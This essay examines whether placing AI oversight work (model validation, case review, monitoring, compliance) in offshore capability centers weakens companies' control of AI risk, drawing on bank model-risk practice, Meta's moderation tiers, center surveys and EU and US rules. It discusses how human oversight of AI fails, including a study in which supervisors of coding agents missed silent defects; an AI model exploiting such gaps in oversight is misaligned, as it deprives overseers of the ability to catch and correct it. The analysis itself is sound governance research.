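# Offshored AI oversight work and whether distance from decision makers weakens control of AI risk

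## Capability centers, oversight work and what makes oversight effective

A global capability center is an office that a multinational company owns in another country and uses to do work for the whole group. The industry shortens the name to GCC, and some firms still say "captive center". A bank with headquarters in New York might employ a few thousand people in Bengaluru who maintain its software, reconcile its accounts and test its credit models. They are the bank's own staff, they follow its policies, and their managers report up its chain of command. A vendor is an outside company that does such work under contract, with its own employees and its own bosses. Offshoring covers both arrangements, since the word means only that work has moved to another country. (Outsourcing, which people often use as a synonym, means that another company does the work. That company may sit across the street.)

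Some staff at capability centers check AI systems by reviewing outputs, monitoring systems in use, testing models and writing compliance records. The executives who can release, change or stop a system often work on another continent. It is hard to tell whether this distance weakens a company's control over AI risk, because it tends to come with small budgets, quotas and vendor contracts, any of which could weaken control on its own.

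Firms first went abroad for cheap skilled labor. India's Chief Economic Adviser, V. Anantha Nageswaran, told a business summit in July 2026 that the centers "first came to India for cost; they stayed for capability", according to IANS's *India hosts half of the world's GCCs* (2026). HFS Research's *Ownership is the next imperative for India's GCCs to become generative enterprises* (2026) still lists cheaper AI talent near the top of the reasons for going there. It also gives a reason that matters more for oversight, which is that a company doing its AI work in a center it owns keeps its intellectual property private and controls the results. Such a company should find it easier to show reviewers the inside of a system than if a vendor's staff did the work, though nothing obliges it to.

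India had 2,117 capability centers in the 2026 financial year, with about 2.36 million staff and $98.4 billion in revenue, according to *India's GCCs are increasingly leading the AI mandate for global enterprises* (2026) from Nasscom, the trade association of India's technology industry. Nasscom produced the count with Zinnov, a consultancy that helps firms set up such centers, and Zinnov's *GCC Landscape in India 2026* (2026) dates the figure to March 2026. The number of centers has grown 32% since the 2021 financial year, and Nageswaran puts India's share of the world total at around half. Other hubs include Mexico, Poland, Malaysia, Romania and the Philippines, all of which supplied respondents to a survey by EY (2025). Nasscom and Zinnov both have an interest in a large number, and their count covers every kind of work, so it gives little indication of how many staff oversee AI. Nasscom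 also counts 250,000 AI professionals in the centers but doesn't separate the people who build systems from the people who check them.

### Four kinds of oversight work

Oversight work means people checking an AI system or its outputs. Their job titles vary widely (analyst, moderator, validator, tutor), so "reviewer" here refers to all of them.

The most familiar kind of oversight work is reviewing single outputs or cases. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors at a German university who did this for three months. An AI learning assistant chatted with 159 statistics students. Each week, every tutor read anonymous logs of at least five conversations, looked for bad behavior by the assistant, and wrote down what it should have done instead.

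Monitoring a deployed system means looking for patterns across many cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a hospital tool that flags bleeding in head scans. A clinical safety officer monitors the tool by tracking its accuracy over weeks to catch a slow decline that no single scan would reveal, whereas a radiologist who corrects the tool's report on one patient is reviewing a case.

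Evaluation, or validation, comes before release. One test in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) checks that a human operator can take control of the system at any time while it runs. The tester reports a finding, and somebody else normally decides what to do about it.

Then there is the documenting of compliance. Under Articles 9 to 15 of the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems need technical documentation, event records and evidence of risk management, among other things, and a typical task is to assemble the file showing that a system logs what it should. Software takes over only some of this. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) found only four automated checkers that covered record-keeping at all. Written policy can also run well ahead of practice: in a survey of 500 Indian centers for Infosys' *AI-first Global Capability Centers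 Index 2026* (2026), almost 80% had a responsible-AI policy and under a third enforced it consistently. (Infosys sells services in this market.)

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, use a narrower definition of "human oversight" that covers only people who can correct a system in operation, which excludes pre-release testers. The wider definition is more useful for the question of distance, because a validator who reports a failed test and a case reviewer who raises a warning are in much the same position if nobody reads what they write.

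### Four distances

A reviewer's distance from the decision maker (the person or body who can release, change, restrict or stop the system) can mean kilometers, time zones, levels of hierarchy, or the legal boundary between a client and its vendor. Reviewers are far away in one sense but close in another more often than one might expect.

An analyst in the New York bank's Bengaluru center who finds a fault in a credit model is some 13,000 kilometers from headquarters and about ten hours ahead of it. But according to Nasscom, 64% of the people who run Indian centers also hold a global functional role, and AI governance is among the responsibilities it mentions. If her site head is one of them, the person who can suspend the model may be only one management level above her. A vendor's contractor in the New York tower might work one floor below the product team, but his warning may still have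 to pass through his own supervisor, the vendor's account manager and the bank's contract manager before it reaches anyone who can act.

Owning a center doesn't guarantee that it is close to decision makers, either. HFS Research says a center resembles "an expensive vendor that the enterprise happens to own" when headquarters denies it decision rights.

Physical distance doesn't determine the time difference. In winter, Mexico City keeps the same time as Chicago, while Bengaluru is eleven and a half hours ahead. How much that gap matters depends on the system. Baum and Laux focus on whether a person can intervene before an output takes effect, and treat elapsed time as secondary. If a lender holds its automated decisions overnight and releases them after a batch review, a reviewer in a time zone half a day away can stop a bad decision as well as anyone. If a chatbot has already sent its answer,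 even a reviewer in the next room is too late for that customer and can only improve later answers. Time zones matter in the cases between these, where harm builds over hours while the person with the power to stop it is asleep.

Hierarchical distance is not always a defect. Gaube and colleagues argue that good oversight may often require several people, levels and organizations, provided that each party has clear tasks. A radiologist who relies on a tool all day has reasons to trust it that a compliance officer two levels away doesn't share. Gaube and colleagues also warn that monitoring suffers when information arrives late or is scattered across several systems, which is the more obvious risk of spreading people out.

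### What effective oversight requires

Several recent papers start from a definition by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, a group of psychologists, lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists. They take the main purpose of oversight to be the reduction of risk, and ask what a person needs in order to achieve it. Their answer has four parts, and a person who lacks any of them is not effective:

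- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would prevent it.
- Self-control: the person can decide on an action and carry it through, which includes staying attentive.
- Fitting intentions: the person actually wants to reduce the risk, and no conflicting interest gets in the way.

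On their account, the first three together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also intends to do the job. All of this comes in degrees, and how much knowledge or power is enough depends on the system.

A reviewer can have causal power over an AI system without being able to stop it. For a tool that ranks university applicants, Sterz and colleagues think it might be enough that the reviewer can disregard the ranking and forward the problem to the supplier. An offshore reviewer who can only escalate (pass a case or a warning to someone with more authority) may therefore still have causal power, as long as that person responds. If headquarters ignores such reports by default, the reviewer has only a "pseudo-option", an action that seems to influence the system but doesn't.

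Sterz and colleagues deliberately left competence off the list. Competence is roughly knowing what to do and being able to do it, so they treat it as something that helps a person meet the four conditions, while granting that nobody is likely to be effective without it. Gaube and colleagues, who include two of the 2024 authors, give it a more central place. They list skill among the things a person needs in order to intervene, along with authority, willingness, a correct picture of the situation and coordination with other overseers. The later version is better for comparing offices because companies pay for skill, and a cheap office may simply have bought less of it, which is easy to mistake for an effect of distance. The things to check in any office are therefore power over the outcome, access to the relevant information, competence, and motives that fit the task. Attention, which the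 2024 definition treats as part of self-control, depends heavily on how much work there is and how dull it gets.

Experiments have begun to test parts of this. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people watched a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, while an AI system limited them to six, four, two or one of the possible actions. People given one action felt less responsible for a crash, less involved in causing it and less informed about the situation than people given a choice. There was no detectable difference between having two, four or six actions. These results fit the idea of the pseudo-option quite well, but they are reports of feelings from volunteers with little drone experience. The people given one action also made the best decisions, because the simulated AI kept the right action available in all but the final emergency. A reviewer who can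 only click "approve" may therefore feel less responsible without the outcomes getting worse, as long as the system is right.

The evidence on information gives weaker support for bringing all oversight back to headquarters. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people who supervised AI agents on coding tasks. They ran tests and inspected outputs but still failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence stayed flat across tasks, while their success at finding defects varied substantially. These people had direct access to the agent's work, so a reviewer at headquarters would also miss some of what a reviewer in Manila misses.

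Competence can also decay in any location. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI systems erodes the abilities that oversight needs. Many employees will dare to reject an AI result only if their organization protects that choice, according to *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026). Sterz and colleagues point out that accountability can also weaken oversight, because a reviewer who must file a report after every override, and who doubts that the explanation will satisfy anyone, may stop overriding.

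The German tutors worked at the same university as the lecturer and met the teaching assistants for an hour every week. They found the task mostly tolerable and felt free to do it their own way, but they could not tell whether their comments changed anything. The lecturer wanted to assess the quality of the feedback first, and the project used it only once to update the AI assistant. Faas and colleagues tried six changes to the interface, but the tutors remained unsure whether their comments mattered. Eight tutors on one course can't establish much in general, but their case shows that reviewers can be cut off from the system they review even on a single campus.

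### The question

Sterz and colleagues name sixteen factors that help or hinder an overseer, including intervention options, training, exhaustion, role conflict and time pressure. They don't list location. They don't claim that the list is complete, but the omission makes sense, since distance alone doesn't prevent an overseer from using a stop button or reading a log file. If distance does harm, it must do so through something more specific, such as the overseer having less context or a manager taking a stranger's warning less seriously.

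Suppose two reviewers have the same training, pay, caseload and employer, but one works a floor below the decision maker and the other works in Bengaluru. Does the one in Bengaluru have less power over the outcome, worse information, weaker skills after a few years, or less reason to speak up? Does she catch fewer faults as a result, or do fewer of her findings lead to a change?

This comparison must hold budget, starting skill and contract equal, because a company can choose them separately from location. Authority and information must be allowed to vary. If headquarters gives distant staff fewer powers because it doesn't know them, that is an effect of distance, and a study that held authority constant would miss it. A quota that a firm sets to save money, and would also set at home, is not an effect of distance and should be held equal.

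*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where a reviewer is formally present but lacks the practical capacity to judge independently. It recommends testing explicitly whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection they need. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) similarly contrasts checklists with empirical trials of whether oversight works in a given setting. Two reviewers could pass the same checklist even if one is less effective. A trial could reveal the difference by planting the same faults in front of both and following each warning to the person able to act on it.

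## AI oversight work placed in capability centers

HSBC, a London-based bank, validates some of its AI models from Bengaluru. HSBC's *Senior Assistant Vice President* (2025), a job advertisement from July of that year, is for a validator there with five to ten years of experience. The validator would evaluate models rather than review cases, examining each model's inputs, calculations, outputs and underlying theory, as well as the relevance and completeness of its data. They would also judge whether the model suits its purpose and whether its developers have documented and implemented it properly, then write a report on any problems.

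### Model validation at two banks

Large banks commonly divide risk control into three "lines of defense". The people who build, own and use a model form the first line, independent checkers the second, and internal auditors the third. HSBC puts its validators in the second line, in Model Risk Management, a global function with teams in every region. A Chief Model Risk Officer heads the function, which reports directly to the Group Chief Risk and Compliance Officer. HSBC says in an advertisement for another Bengaluru post that this arrangement keeps the function independent of the parts of the bank that develop and own models.

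The reporting line here follows the function rather than the office, so a validator in Bengaluru who finds fault with a lending model doesn't work, even indirectly, for the executive who wants to use it. A validator in London has the same protection. Distance adds no layer of hierarchy here, at least on paper.

Some of the power to sign off is in Bengaluru too. HSBC's *Associate Director, MRM Validation* there can approve validation reports, decisions and remediation (the repairs that follow a bad review) as a delegate of the Global Model Risk Steward, who is the Chief Model Risk Officer. The delegate does this "as required", so the steward presumably decides how much to delegate. HSBC's *Model Risk Lead, Retail IFRS9*, also in Bengaluru, covers models that estimate future loan losses under an international accounting standard. The holder of this post stands in for the global head of the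 function when necessary and takes part in meetings with regulators.

Validators at this level are also expected to challenge model owners. HSBC's *Associate Director, MRM Validation Lead* role includes questioning whether owners have applied the bank's policy correctly and reviewing their plans for repairs. This is close to what bank supervisors call "effective challenge", which is critical review by people with the competence, incentives and influence to get a model changed. This team covers retail credit. The models HSBC lists for validation more broadly include ones that monitor transactions, select customers and support personnel decisions, and some use machine learning.

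JPMorgan Chase has a similar arrangement. Built In's *Model Risk Governance and Review Associate*, a posting for a junior validator of asset management models in Bengaluru, places the job in a global team called Model Risk Governance and Review, which is part of the bank's Risk Management and Compliance organization. Another Bengaluru group reviews AI and machine learning models across the corporate and investment bank, except those used in trading. JPMorgan Chase's *Model Risk Governance & Review*, a posting for a more senior validator in the city, covers the consumer bank. That validator checks whether a model's concept is sound, its assumptions reasonable, its inputs reliable and its testing complete. The bank therefore does at least part of this work in Bengaluru for three different businesses, and the work involves judging models, not just preparing paperwork for others to judge.

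The people who build the models may be nearby as well. HSBC's *Associate Director, Data and Analytics* (2026) is for an AI engineer in Bengaluru on the group-wide team that handles AI strategy, shared platforms and responsible development. A validator in the same city could find it easier to question such an engineer than a colleague in London would. (She might also find it harder to fail the work of someone she has lunch with, which is a reason to keep the reporting lines apart.)

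Job advertisements describe what an employer wants a post to be, but they can't show how often a validator in Bengaluru rejects a model or what happens afterwards. Two banks are also a small sample. Both can fit AI into the validation systems they already had for credit and pricing models, while a social media platform's safety staff or an AI developer's red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) may work under very different arrangements.

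### How common such work is

Nasscom's *Owning the AI Agenda* (2026) is the survey that comes closest to covering AI oversight. The trade association produced it in May with Zinnov and the data and AI services company Tiger Analytics. It draws on more than 75 surveys and interviews with center heads and technology leaders, plus three roundtables. Of the centers, 47% had a local committee for governance, risk and compliance, 30% had a local AI ethics committee, and 51% had neither. Nasscom infers that the centers with neither rely on the parent company's global structures.

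A missing local committee isn't necessarily a weakness. HSBC's validators get their independence from a global function, and a committee in Bengaluru that could only give advice would add little to that independence. It matters more whether anyone from the center is present when the parent company discusses risk. In Nasscom's survey, 57% of centers contributed to the governance frameworks in the company-wide AI strategy, but only 21% had their AI leadership represented on the parent's risk and compliance steering committee, compared with 64% on its technology committee.

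"Governance" is a broad term in these surveys. Nasscom asked leaders to rank six kinds of AI risk by their priority in the company's strategy. Data privacy scored 5.43 and cybersecurity 4.79, while fairness, inaccuracy or drift, and explainability all scored below 3. Those last three are much of what a model validator checks. I would guess that AI governance in many centers consists mostly of data protection and security, with little testing of whether a model gives good answers.

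AI development also seems to be growing faster than the work of controlling AI systems. In a survey of 47 center leaders in May and June 2026, HFS Research found that 55% had expanded AI and machine learning development over the previous 18 months, while 15% had expanded cybersecurity or risk operations. Some centers reported that AI had sped up coding but that validating and testing the code was taking longer than usual.

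The best-known hiring figures have been attributed to two different sources. The Mainstream's *GCCs emerge as key drivers of AI governance for global enterprises* attributes to EY the finding that 29% of centers are hiring AI governance architects and cybersecurity specialists, and 21% are hiring AI policy and risk strategists. EY's November 2025 survey does not contain these figures. They almost certainly come from NLB Services, a staffing company. Sahu (2025), in *India's GCC workforce to reach 3.46 million by 2030*, gave the same percentages for nearly the same job titles and attributed them to an NLB study of 321 center leaders in six Indian cities, conducted from July to October 2025.

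NLB described these roles as "emerging", which is weaker than saying that 29% of centers are hiring for them. The 29% also combines AI governance with cybersecurity, so it doesn't measure the share of centers that want people to oversee AI.

The same study forecast that more than 60% of centers would set up dedicated AI safety and governance teams by 2026, according to CRN India's *AI Adoption Thrust propels Indian GCC workforce to reach 3.46 million*. NLB Services' *2025-2030 Outlook* (2025) gives what looks like the same number as the share of centers that will embed AI governance and bias audits in their operations, which a center could do without a dedicated team. Nasscom's finding that half of centers had no local committee in May 2026 suggests that the forecast was optimistic, though a center can have a team without a committee.

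Consultants are encouraging centers to take on more of this work. EY's *The Agentic AI-first Global Capability Center* (2026) proposes that AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps) should do most of a center's routine work, while staff handle the exceptions. "Agent performance supervisors" would monitor the live agents, assess the quality of their output and manage the queue of exceptions. Governance leads would be responsible for the ethical, regulatory and audit rules. In EY's example of a 250-person center doing finance and supply chain work, agents remove 30 to 35% of the manual effort and some staff move into governance. Under this plan, centers would do more oversight largely because they already do the work that needs overseeing.

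EY's timetable is less reassuring because it schedules building and piloting agents for months 2 to 10 and "embedding" governance for months 10 to 12. Yet the same paper warns that centers that deploy AI before establishing governance end up managing failures.

### Why the surveys seem to disagree about decisions

A center can employ many reviewers and still have little say over what its parent company does. Three often-quoted surveys seem at first to conflict on how much say the centers have.

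EY's *What's next for India's GCCs?* (2025) reports an online survey of center leaders from August to October 2025. On influence over global decisions, 52% reported shared accountability, 26% were consulted, 20% had full ownership in select areas and 2% had no influence. EY doesn't state how many centers answered, though it gave a sample of 88 for the previous edition (EY, 2024). The wording differs in EY's press release, *58% GCCs in India investing in Agentic AI* (2025), where "consulted" becomes "formally consulted" and the 20% are only "on their way" to full ownership in select areas.

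HFS Research surveyed 47 leaders of capability centers, and 83% said that their center contributes measurable outcomes. HFS's headline gives this figure as the share of owner companies that consider their centers mission-critical, although the owners were not surveyed. A better measure of importance is the 64% of leaders who said that losing their center would have a significant or company-wide effect. Only 17% of the leaders, or eight people, said that their center has full authority over decisions and budgets.

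The most recent figure comes from the staffing firm TeamLease Digital, which found that nearly 44% of centers now own platforms, products, AI adoption and business-critical outcomes, according to IANS's *Nearly 44 pc of India's GCCs now own platforms, AI outcomes* (2026). IANS doesn't describe the sample or give the question asked, and it's unclear whether a center had to own all four to count. Two other figures in the story, on generative and agentic AI, match EY's 2025 results, so TeamLease may have taken part of its report from other organizations' surveys.

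Most of the conflict disappears once the answers stand next to what each one measures:

| What the center has | Share of centers | Survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared accountability for global decisions | 52% | EY |
| Ownership of global platforms or products | 51% | HFS Research |
| Ownership of platforms, products, AI adoption and outcomes | 44% | TeamLease, in IANS |
| Full ownership of decisions in select areas | 20% | EY |
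| Full ownership of strategic decisions and budgets | 17% | HFS Research |
| A role beyond execution in AI, such as setting priorities and owning outcomes | 13% | Nasscom |
| Ownership of products from end to end | 13% | HFS Research |

About half of centers share responsibility for something, and between an eighth and a fifth control something outright. The same center can be in both groups. For example, an insurer's center in Pune might run the claims platform for the whole company, while the head of the center chooses the platform's AI tools jointly with an executive at headquarters, and headquarters sets the budget. She could truthfully report shared accountability to EY, ownership of a platform to TeamLease, and a lack of full authority over decisions and budgets to HFS Research.

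The lower figures are more informative for oversight, because sharing accountability may bring blame without any power to act. HFS Research calls the gap "accountability without authority", and 28% of its respondents named limited autonomy in decisions as one of their biggest challenges. EY found that 79% of centers had less than a tenth of leadership roles based in India. This is slightly at odds with Nasscom's earlier finding that most heads of Indian centers also hold a global role, but both can be true if a center has one well-connected leader and few others. A reviewer's access to headquarters would then depend heavily on that leader.

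Even the lower figures are about running a business rather than checking AI. HFS Research suggests testing whether headquarters has really empowered a center by asking if the center's head can approve a million-dollar AI investment without calling headquarters. A center head might have that authority but no say over whether a faulty model stays in use, or might lack it while a validator at the same center has delegated power to approve validation reports, as at HSBC. The 17% therefore doesn't measure the share of centers whose reviewers can act on what they find.

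Capability centers' limited control over AI spending restricts oversight. Nasscom found that 43% of centers had no AI budget of their own and that 36% had some discretionary AI money. This money averaged 3 to 5% of the AI budget, and centers spent it mainly on exploring new uses and on training. A center that wanted an extra round of testing would usually have to ask someone else to pay for it.

Companies that sell services to capability centers produced most of these figures. EY advises on setting centers up and prints its partners' contact details throughout the survey. HFS Research worked with ANSR, which builds centers for multinationals, and NLB and TeamLease supply staff. The bias is hard to correct for because it can run in either direction. A consultancy gains when centers look important, and also when they seem to lack something it sells. Most respondents were center leaders, who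 have reasons to rate their own centers highly.

None of the surveys measures whether oversight works. They don't count the faults that reviewers found or missed, or track whether headquarters acted on warnings. The Infosys finding that few centers consistently enforce their responsible-AI policy comes closest, but it relies on the centers' own reports.

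## Authority to stop, change or overrule an AI system

HSBC lets a senior validator in Bengaluru approve reports on behalf of its Chief Model Risk Officer. Her control depends on what happens when she rejects a model. If the officer studies her report and often overrules her, he still runs the process. If he never has time to read it and the bank does what she wrote, she controls the model in practice, even though she doesn't hold his title.

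*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes "formal authority", the right to decide, from "real authority", effective control over the decision. Different people can hold the two because checking a subordinate's advice takes time and knowledge. A boss can always reverse a subordinate, but he will hold back if she knows much more than he does and wants roughly the same things, since his own choice would probably be worse.

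Their model has a principal (here, an executive at headquarters) and an agent (a reviewer). Several courses of action are open, some of them harmful, and at first neither person can tell them apart. The executive learns the facts with probability E and the reviewer with probability e. Both probabilities rise with effort, and effort is costly. If the executive learns the facts, he picks the option he likes best. If only the reviewer learns them, she recommends her favorite and he accepts it. If neither does, they do nothing. The executive's expected gain is

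E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − the cost of his effort

where B is what his favorite option is worth to him, and α is the fraction of that value he can expect when the reviewer gets her way. Aghion and Tirole call α "congruence". It is close to 1 when the two people want the same things.

The reviewer has real authority when she knows the facts and the executive doesn't. This happens with probability (1 − E)·e, where E is the probability that the executive learns the facts and e is the probability that the reviewer does. If he learns the facts in one case in five and she does in three in five, her judgment settles 48% of cases and his settles 20%. In the other 32%, neither knows enough to act.

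Anything that makes it harder for the executive to inform himself therefore shifts real authority to the reviewer. Aghion and Tirole discuss bosses with too many subordinates and decisions that can't wait. They don't discuss distance, but it would have the same effect if it made checking harder. An executive in New York who needs a late-night call to review a Bengaluru validator's reasoning will presumably do it less often. The validator then has more reason to investigate, because her reward for learning the facts is proportional to (1 − E), where E is the share of cases headquarters settles by itself. If that share rose from 20% to 60%, an extra hour of her work would be worth half as much to her.

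On this account, distance gives offshore reviewers more say, contrary to the usual worry that it gives them less. But this result depends on an assumption that often fails for AI systems.

### Rejecting an output and pausing a system

A hypothetical reviewer in Manila checks loan refusals for a European bank. The bank's model refuses 2,000 applications a day, and she receives 50 of them and may reverse any of those refusals. After a week she notices that the model refuses nearly everyone who has recently moved house. She can correct this in her own queue, and if nobody re-examines her reversals, she has both formal and real authority over those cases. She has no formal authority over the other 1,950, where the model makes the same mistake. To fix those, she has to persuade someone who can change or pause the model.

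In Aghion and Tirole's theory, an executive accepts advice he can't check because he gains nothing from inaction. They point out in a footnote that his automatic acceptance depends on this assumption. A lending model keeps earning money if no one intervenes, so an executive who receives an unverified recommendation to pause it has a good reason to wait.

Suppose a reviewer warns of a fault in a bank's AI model. Pausing the model would cost the bank €200,000 a day, and the fault, if real, costs €1 million a day. An executive who can't check the warning should pause the model only if he thinks the reviewer has at least a 20% chance of being right. He might put the chance at 30% for someone he has worked with for years and at 10% for a stranger in Manila, so he would pause the model if the warning came from his colleague but not if the same warning came from the stranger.

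When a reviewer reports that a model is fine, a busy executive has little reason to look further, so the reviewer's approval is effectively final. A distant reviewer could easily end up with real authority to approve a system but very little to stop one.

How much the executive's trust in a reviewer matters depends on the kind of evidence the reviewer sends. Aghion and Tirole distinguish "hard" information, which the recipient can verify immediately at no cost, from "soft" information, which is only a suggestion. A failed test that headquarters can rerun in ten minutes carries the same weight whether the reviewer works in Manila or in the next office. But if she reports only a sense that something is off with the system's refusals, the executive's opinion of her determines how much weight the report gets.

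### Two tiers of moderation at Meta

Large social media platforms have built this division of powers into their rules. At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, software first decides which user reports a person will see. "At scale" reviewers, who handle most cases, then apply fixed rules. Meta reserves some rules for smaller specialized teams, which see a post only when someone escalates it. These teams can weigh context and grant exceptions, such as leaving up a newsworthy post that breaks a rule. An at-scale reviewer who recognizes a violation of a reserved rule can't remove the post under that rule.

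The clearest criticism of this arrangement comes from the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but Meta only has to respond to the Board's wider recommendations. The Board's *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling* concerns a Facebook post from September 2024. In the video, an AI imitation of the retired Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário urged people to download a gambling game called Plinko and suggested that they could earn more from it than from working as a teacher or bus driver. The voice didn't match his lips, and the link led to a different game. The post had more than 600,000 views, and users reported it over 50 times. Meta disabled the advertisement made from the post but left the post up until the Board took the case.

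Meta forbids users from impersonating famous people to defraud others, but only its specialized teams may enforce that rule. Meta told the Board that enforcement requires checking whether the celebrity really endorsed the product, which takes expertise and context. It also feared that at-scale reviewers in different regions would disagree about what counts as a "fake persona".

The Board thought this made the rule likely to go unenforced. It didn't think spotting this fake took an expert, though some fakes do, and it recommended giving at-scale reviewers a list of signs to look for, such as AI watermarks or a mismatch between sound and picture. It added that celebrities with genuine endorsements often have other protection against wrongful removal, including "cross-check", Meta's system of extra review for certain accounts. The Board suspected that Meta was tolerating a large amount of fraud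 to avoid a few mistaken removals. A search of Meta's advertising library found more than 3,900 active advertisements for "Plinko app", including several videos with similar AI-generated endorsements.

However, this post would have stayed online even if reviewers had full authority, because Meta didn't prioritize the user's report or the later appeal for human review. A reviewer who had received the case might also have caught it under another rule, Meta's spam policy, which forbids misleading links. The case is therefore better evidence of how Meta assigns authority than of how much harm comes from limiting reviewers' authority.

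In August 2025, Meta said in its formal reply, *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling*, that it was assessing whether it could enforce the rule more widely and was working on tools to help human reviewers match celebrities' faces. In the meantime, it would apply the rule only to escalated posts. Meta also said that judging whether something is fake, or whether a person is a celebrity, can require regional expertise. That is an odd reason to keep the decision with a central team, because a reviewer who handles Brazilian posts every day probably knows Ronaldo and his usual sponsors better than a specialist who covers the whole world.

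Meta's worry about consistency is more convincing, because thousands of people will apply a vague rule in different ways. The Board's remedy takes this into account by using a list of signs to turn a judgment into something closer to a fixed rule. At-scale reviewers could then remove more posts without getting much more discretion.

A similar bottleneck affects the labels that tell users a video is AI-generated. In March 2026 the Oversight Board found that Meta labeled AI videos only if the user disclosed the use of AI or the case reached its Content Policy team, which seldom happened. The Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* asked for clearer escalation channels from at-scale review so that Meta could apply its stronger "High Risk" labels much more often. Meta has since described three of the Board's recommendations as partly implemented, according to the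 Board's *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*.

A drawback of reserving decisions for a team near the top is that the team may be closer to the company's commercial interests. The Board advised Meta to keep business considerations out of its process for reviewing content with human rights implications, including the escalation paths, and to ensure that the team in charge doesn't report to the staff who manage government relations. Meta agreed to do this only in part.

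This evidence does not isolate the effect of distance. Meta explained the fake-persona restriction by the type of reviewer, not the reviewer's location. Outsourcing makes the effect of distance even harder to isolate. The Oversight Board noted in another case that outsourced reviewers handled one of Meta's queues. Where lower-tier reviewers work for a vendor in another country and upper-tier reviewers work for Meta, the two groups differ in rank, employer and location.

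### Effective challenge in banks

US bank supervisors have thought about the authority of reviewers for longer than most. Their central document was the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers know as SR 11-7. (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.) Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", the kind of critical review that gets a model changed. This depends on three things:

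- Incentives are stronger when the challengers are separate from the developers, and when pay and company culture reward criticism.
- Competence covers technical skill and, for validators, familiarity with the line of business that uses the model.
- Influence comes from explicit authority, stature within the bank and support from senior management.

The guidance said that validators should have explicit authority to challenge developers and users and to escalate their findings, and that they should report to someone with enough standing to get problems fixed. If validation revealed significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until it had resolved them.

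An offshore validation team can meet the competence standard if the bank hires well. In its advertisement for a Bengaluru validator, HSBC asked for five to ten years of experience, which suggests it wasn't looking for cheap junior staff. It is harder to hire people who are familiar with the business. A validator who has always lived in India may not know that many Americans pay down their card debt when their tax refunds arrive, and so may miss a seasonal pattern that a credit model should include. She can learn this from colleagues or from the data, but only if someone notices that she needs to.

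Distance from the developers may improve validators' incentives, but HSBC also has AI engineers in Bengaluru, so its validators there rely on separate reporting lines for independence. The agencies wrote in 2011 that reporting lines can support independence, but that supervisors should judge it by actions and outcomes. A validator whose promotion depends on pleasing a business unit in London isn't independent, even if the organization chart shows separate reporting lines.

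Influence is the hardest of the three for an offshore team to obtain. A bank can write explicit authority into any job, as HSBC has done. Stature is harder to grant when a center has few senior posts, as many Indian centers do, and support from above depends on people the validator may rarely meet.

Validators at headquarters also struggle to influence decisions. In a Risk.net column, *The loneliness of the model risk manager*, senior model risk executives say that bank leaders acknowledge their warnings but rarely act on them urgently unless a regulator steps in. At some banks, managers press the model risk team until an inconvenient result looks better. The executives blame boards' priorities and the choice of chief risk officers, and the column doesn't mention distance. Its sources are anonymous, and it doesn't count cases. The executives often named Barclays and JP Morgan as banks that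 take the work more seriously. JPMorgan Chase has validators in Bengaluru, who may well have more influence than validators at the headquarters of a bank whose leaders ignore warnings.

In their 2011 guidance, the agencies wrote that the influence of validation may show in a pattern of actual cases in which a bank changed a model, or its use of one, because of validation. A bank with validators in New York and Bengaluru could take models of similar importance and compare how often serious findings from each office led to a change. It would also have to compare how many serious findings each office raised. Aghion and Tirole warn that counting how often a boss overrules people can mislead, because people who expect to be overruled stop proposing things. If the Bengaluru team's findings always lead to changes, the team may have stopped raising those it expects the bank to reject.

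Under the same guidance, banks should track how often their staff override a model's output and study the reasons, because a high override rate is often a sign that the model needs revision. If the Manila reviewer's bank did this, her 50 daily cases could become evidence about the other 1,950 without anyone having to trust her personally, but only if someone with power over the model looked at the count.

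The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* on April 17, 2026. They expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies kept effective challenge and now describe it as the work of people with expertise, independence, and the standing and influence to bring about change. Neither version's definition of effective challenge mentions location.

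The revised guidance's passages on validation and governance no longer mention validators' explicit authority to challenge and escalate. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is complete if it considers suitable controls. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for failing to follow the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe or unsound practices. If the Risk.net executives are right that banks mostly act when regulators press them to, these changes could weaken validators everywhere, not only in offshore centers such as Bengaluru.

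The revised guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. Traditional machine learning models remain covered. For now, a bank has to decide for itself what effective challenge of a chatbot should look like. The agencies plan to ask the industry for information about such models, according to KPMG (2026).

### What EU law requires

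Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Article 26(2) requires deployers, the organizations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

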